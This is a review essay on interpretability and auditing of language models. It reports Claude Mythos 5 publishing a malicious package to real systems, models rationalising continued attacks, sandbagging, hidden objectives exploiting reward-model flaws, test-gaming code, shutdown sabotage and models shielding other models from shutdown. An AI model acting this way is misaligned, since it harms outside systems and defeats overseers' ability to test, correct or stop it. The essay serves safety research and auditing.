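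The team faced this difficulty when it used the tool to find out whether Claude privately suspects that it is being tested. It could not compare the tool's descriptions with the truth, so it checked whether they varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the tool can identify suspicions that the model does not voice. But the tool would also pass both checks if it only detected that a conversation looked artificial, just as a probe for common opinion passes on the 900 easy statements. Evidence that the suspicion changes what Claude does would distinguish between the two explanations.

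Simpler tools output single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They report that the new version finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. A single word leaves less room for fabrication in translation, but it is also further from a propositional attitude, since "real" could be part of "this is real" or "this is not real".

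### Whether Claude believed the internet was real

Anthropic relied on such tools in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error let it reach the real internet, where it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its written reasoning kept describing the surroundings as simulated. In July the company had reported that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company said it regretted making such a strong claim about belief based on what Claude said it believed.

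The new assessment did use internal evidence. The model's text explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the natural language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the situation was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. It detected the pattern for words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic judged that these results were inconclusive by themselves but weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

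That caution is justified. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small, and the figure of 44 in 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same tool produces descriptions of things as real when a model is in a simulation. There is also reason to doubt the verbalizer's output, because the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the model it describes. When the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, one at a time and without the history, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. If the activations carried the details of, say, a real payment page, the verbalizer could have inferred that the page was real even if Mythos 5 had not.

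Claims about motive are weaker still. Researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to question it, and in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) where it insisted that its actions were harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for its position and would probably have continued, so the descriptions may reflect only the text it was writing. For another model, an internal research system, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But only 15 answers to that question led to a stop, and at the same rate fewer than one of them would be expected to show the signal.

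Behavioural tests complicate the question of belief further. The company reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the system was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in some 45% of runs, about as often as before. When the data included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, it never used the original route to upload the package. By the standard of use, Mythos 5 did not fully believe that it was attacking real systems, because stating that fact plainly changed what it did. It may have had a doubt that was too weak to stop it or that it had learned to set aside. Neither "it believed it was in a simulation" nor "it knew it was not" describes that state well.

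### What Anthropic now uses these tools for

Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities because fully explaining models' mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating their internal activity into text was proving tractable. Such translations now inform monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

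A monitor can be useful without being reliable enough to establish what a model believes. If descriptions that mention deceiving the user help engineers find conversations that deserve a closer look, the engineers can read those conversations, rerun them with changes and decide from all the evidence. A wrong description then wastes some of their time, but it would do much more harm if the company treated the absence of a warning as proof that a model was honest.

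Lindsey gives two examples of models whose written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Cooney's most successful detector read written reasoning. In the September assessment, Anthropic trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its internal tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting what a model writes. As models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will have fewer chances to check internal readings against it.

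## Investigations run with and without internal access

The most direct way to learn what internal access adds is to give it to some investigators but not others, then ask both groups the same question about the same model. Since 2025, researchers have run several such comparisons, mostly on models they had trained to hide something, so that they knew the right answer.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

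In early 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that grades their answers, and these programs have flaws. The researchers trained their model on documents describing such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

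Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and unusual prompts, among other tools.

This result is weak evidence that internal access helps. If access had made no difference and one team in four was going to fail anyway, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which described the flaws that the model exploited, so a team could have made a lot of progress by reading it, without looking at any activations. The only model in the exercise had a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported one in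 a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models alongside models that sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. One group prepared two sandbaggers and three innocent models, and gave some of the five harmless oddities to confuse the investigators. A second group, which could study the models' outputs and activations, judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. When it could also train the models further, it judged two correctly, the same number it would have got right by accusing all five.

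Deception probes gave better evidence of sandbagging than the outputs did, but they also reacted to harmless oddities. Further training was the most useful method. A very small amount restored both sandbagging models to full performance, though it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. This method requires an investigator to be able to change the weights, but not to understand them.

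### Knowledge a model was trained to withhold

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the human teams with small language models as auditors, which let them run thousands of trials. They trained three kinds of secretive model. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another obeyed a coded instruction without revealing it. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it. The auditing model read a conversation, sometimes with extra evidence, and guessed the secret.

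When the conversation contained clues, words and features read from the activations usually helped the auditor. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of evidence from the original model, before it had learned the secret. That evidence did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The helpful evidence therefore came mostly from what the model had learned about its secret.

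Behavioural methods worked best when someone asked the model for its secret outright. They changed the format of the conversation in ways that the model's training in secrecy probably didn't cover, and the auditor then correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Internal evidence helped less because, as Cywiński and colleagues explain, a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

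An artificial secret can also be too easy to find in a model's activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model whose secret word was "smile". The word's probability rose sharply partway through the layers, although the model never wrote it. Training on a few hundred conversations about one secret can bias a model's activations towards it in general. Cywiński and colleagues found that this bias had made internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret-word models in an earlier draft of their paper, so they retrained those models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

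### Audits by AI agents

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

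The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which was behavioural, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied prompts and pass the answers to the agent.

Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger kind of training, internal tools lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

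The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving them. The model's autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Like Fodor's imagined observer of an exposed brain, the agent could not identify what to look for. It also misread behavioural evidence, mistaking a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic for one that flattered its users.

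In other cases, a feature did lead the agent to the right question. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, autoencoder features raised the agent's success from one of 16 runs to eight, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. The scores therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same features.

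*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when behavioural evidence is enough. In its tests, an agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent succeeded without internal tools (correlation 0.79). If newer models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey reports, behavioural audits will lose some of this evidence. The paper also recommends testing internal tools alongside behavioural ones, since anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly talk to it too.

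### Models that appeared to resist shutdown

When nobody has planted a behaviour, investigators have no known answer to check their explanation against. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated whether Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown out of self-preservation or because its instructions conflicted.

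The model had to keep requesting problems and then submit its answers. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut down its machine. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message | 7% |
| In advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
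| In advance, that allowing shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last two versions in the table.

If the model had been trying to survive, it should have resisted most when it expected to be wiped and replaced. Its written reasoning supports the other explanation. In 89% of the cases where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind did not rule out a mild preference for survival that clear instructions could override.

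Palisade's own follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The wording of the instructions again made a large difference, but clearer instructions did not always end the resistance. With them, Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* describes a similar disagreement in 2026. Google DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, but Dawn Song's team reported that models protected other models from shutdown without any such prompting.

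Readers of the DeepMind study also disputed whether its explanation removed the safety concern. One argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning in exactly the way that worries safety researchers, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. A defender of the study replied that a goal the user sets, and can override with a sentence, is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. They disagreed mainly about whether instructions will keep working on more capable models, which this experiment could not test.

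An interpretability team ran the study but relied on written reasoning and changes to the prompt. Another case suggests what internal evidence could have added. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted an activation pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

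The DeepMind team could have subtracted a similar pattern from Gemini and repeated the version in which it complied 7% of the time. If Gemini had then complied much more often, that would have supported the idea that it took the shutdown for a puzzle. The researchers would also have needed to subtract unrelated patterns of the same strength for comparison, because any large change to the activations can disrupt behaviour. Testing directly for a survival motive would have been harder, because finding its pattern requires an example of such a motive in a language model, and there is no agreed example.

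### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Researchers who have internal access must also choose how to use it. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations and might fit accidental patterns.

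Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the opposite. On new kinds of request, including some disguised to get past a model's safeguards, the ordinary probe scored 0.999. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Those with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but worse on new ones. An ordinary probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests when it used the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some useful information.

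The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed the fault before the final comparison, and the fix probably helped the ordinary probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find similar faults. A contributor to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that such results matter little to people who use autoencoders only to discover features they had not thought to look for.

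Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering as well as detection, using two sizes of the model Gemma 2. For steering, a language model gave each answer a mark from 0 to 2 for including the chosen concept ($c$), following the user's instruction ($i$) and reading fluently ($f$). The overall score was

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

or 0 if any mark was 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a perfectly fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. These are the average results:

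| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting means asking a language model whether a text contains the concept (detection) or telling the model to include it (steering). The third method subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This method beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks. The ordinary probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering, so a pattern that is useful for detecting a concept may give little control over it.

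Part of the problem was the automatic labels on the autoencoder features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced them with tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, matching each tag to features that were active on those posts. With the new labels, steering with autoencoder features worked nearly as well as light retraining, though still not as well as prompting. But they kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum, so their result shows only that some features steer well under the right label. An autoencoder may still lack a good feature for a concept an investigator needs.

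Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an unfair advantage in such tests because companies train chatbots to follow prompts. Prompting is also less useful when the model is hiding something. The ordinary probe and the subtraction both require activations, so their success counts in favour of internal access, even though neither explains how the model computes anything.

### Whether to keep looking for mechanisms

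Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should put far less effort into finding mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare language models to the weather and the human mind, in which countless weak interactions produce the overall behaviour. A leading model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same job. Any explanation short enough to follow must therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

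They also cite a long record of disappointments. One technique highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image network, but the highlighted areas barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task. Those parts explained less of its performance when the format of the task changed slightly.

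Their argument about length, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. An investigator may need to explain only one behaviour, such as Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. Meteorologists also rely on mechanisms. They ignore individual molecules, but they base their forecasts on equations for how air moves and heats up.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building up an explanation from neurons and circuits, but not to using internal access. The method they favour, representation engineering, requires that access to find patterns across many neurons and use them to steer the model.

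Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network adds, has moved partway in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several. It recommends that researchers choose a task where they can measure success, try the simplest methods first (such as prompting, reading written reasoning and probing), and invent new ones only if those fail. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as hoping to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps.

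The danger is that researchers may stop trying to understand models at all. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on the same scores with behavioural methods that need fewer resources, only the projects that raise those scores will survive, whether or not they explain anything. A reader commenting on Nanda's essay adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

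Nanda's best answer is that some tasks can themselves measure understanding, such as finding a hidden objective or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. This works when researchers can check the objective or the prediction. It is less useful for guiding basic research whose first testable result may be many years away, and Nanda's team says it prefers work that becomes useful within about ten years.

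### What outside auditors need

Outside auditors can often only query a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough, because access to weights and activations lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model's safeguards, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

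*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replies that behavioural access should be the minimum, and asks when auditors need more. Behavioural tests show what a system does in practice and avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access. Auditors can also use the same tests on models with very different internals. In AuditBench, the best behavioural tools beat every internal tool, which strengthens this reply.

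But those models had a planted behaviour that varied prompts could often bring out. The sandbagging models were harder to catch from their outputs, and further training was the method that worked best on them. In Marks's exercise, the model's training data included documents describing its objective. An auditor who can only query a model cannot retrain it or read those documents, so the case for wider access does not depend on interpretability tools alone.
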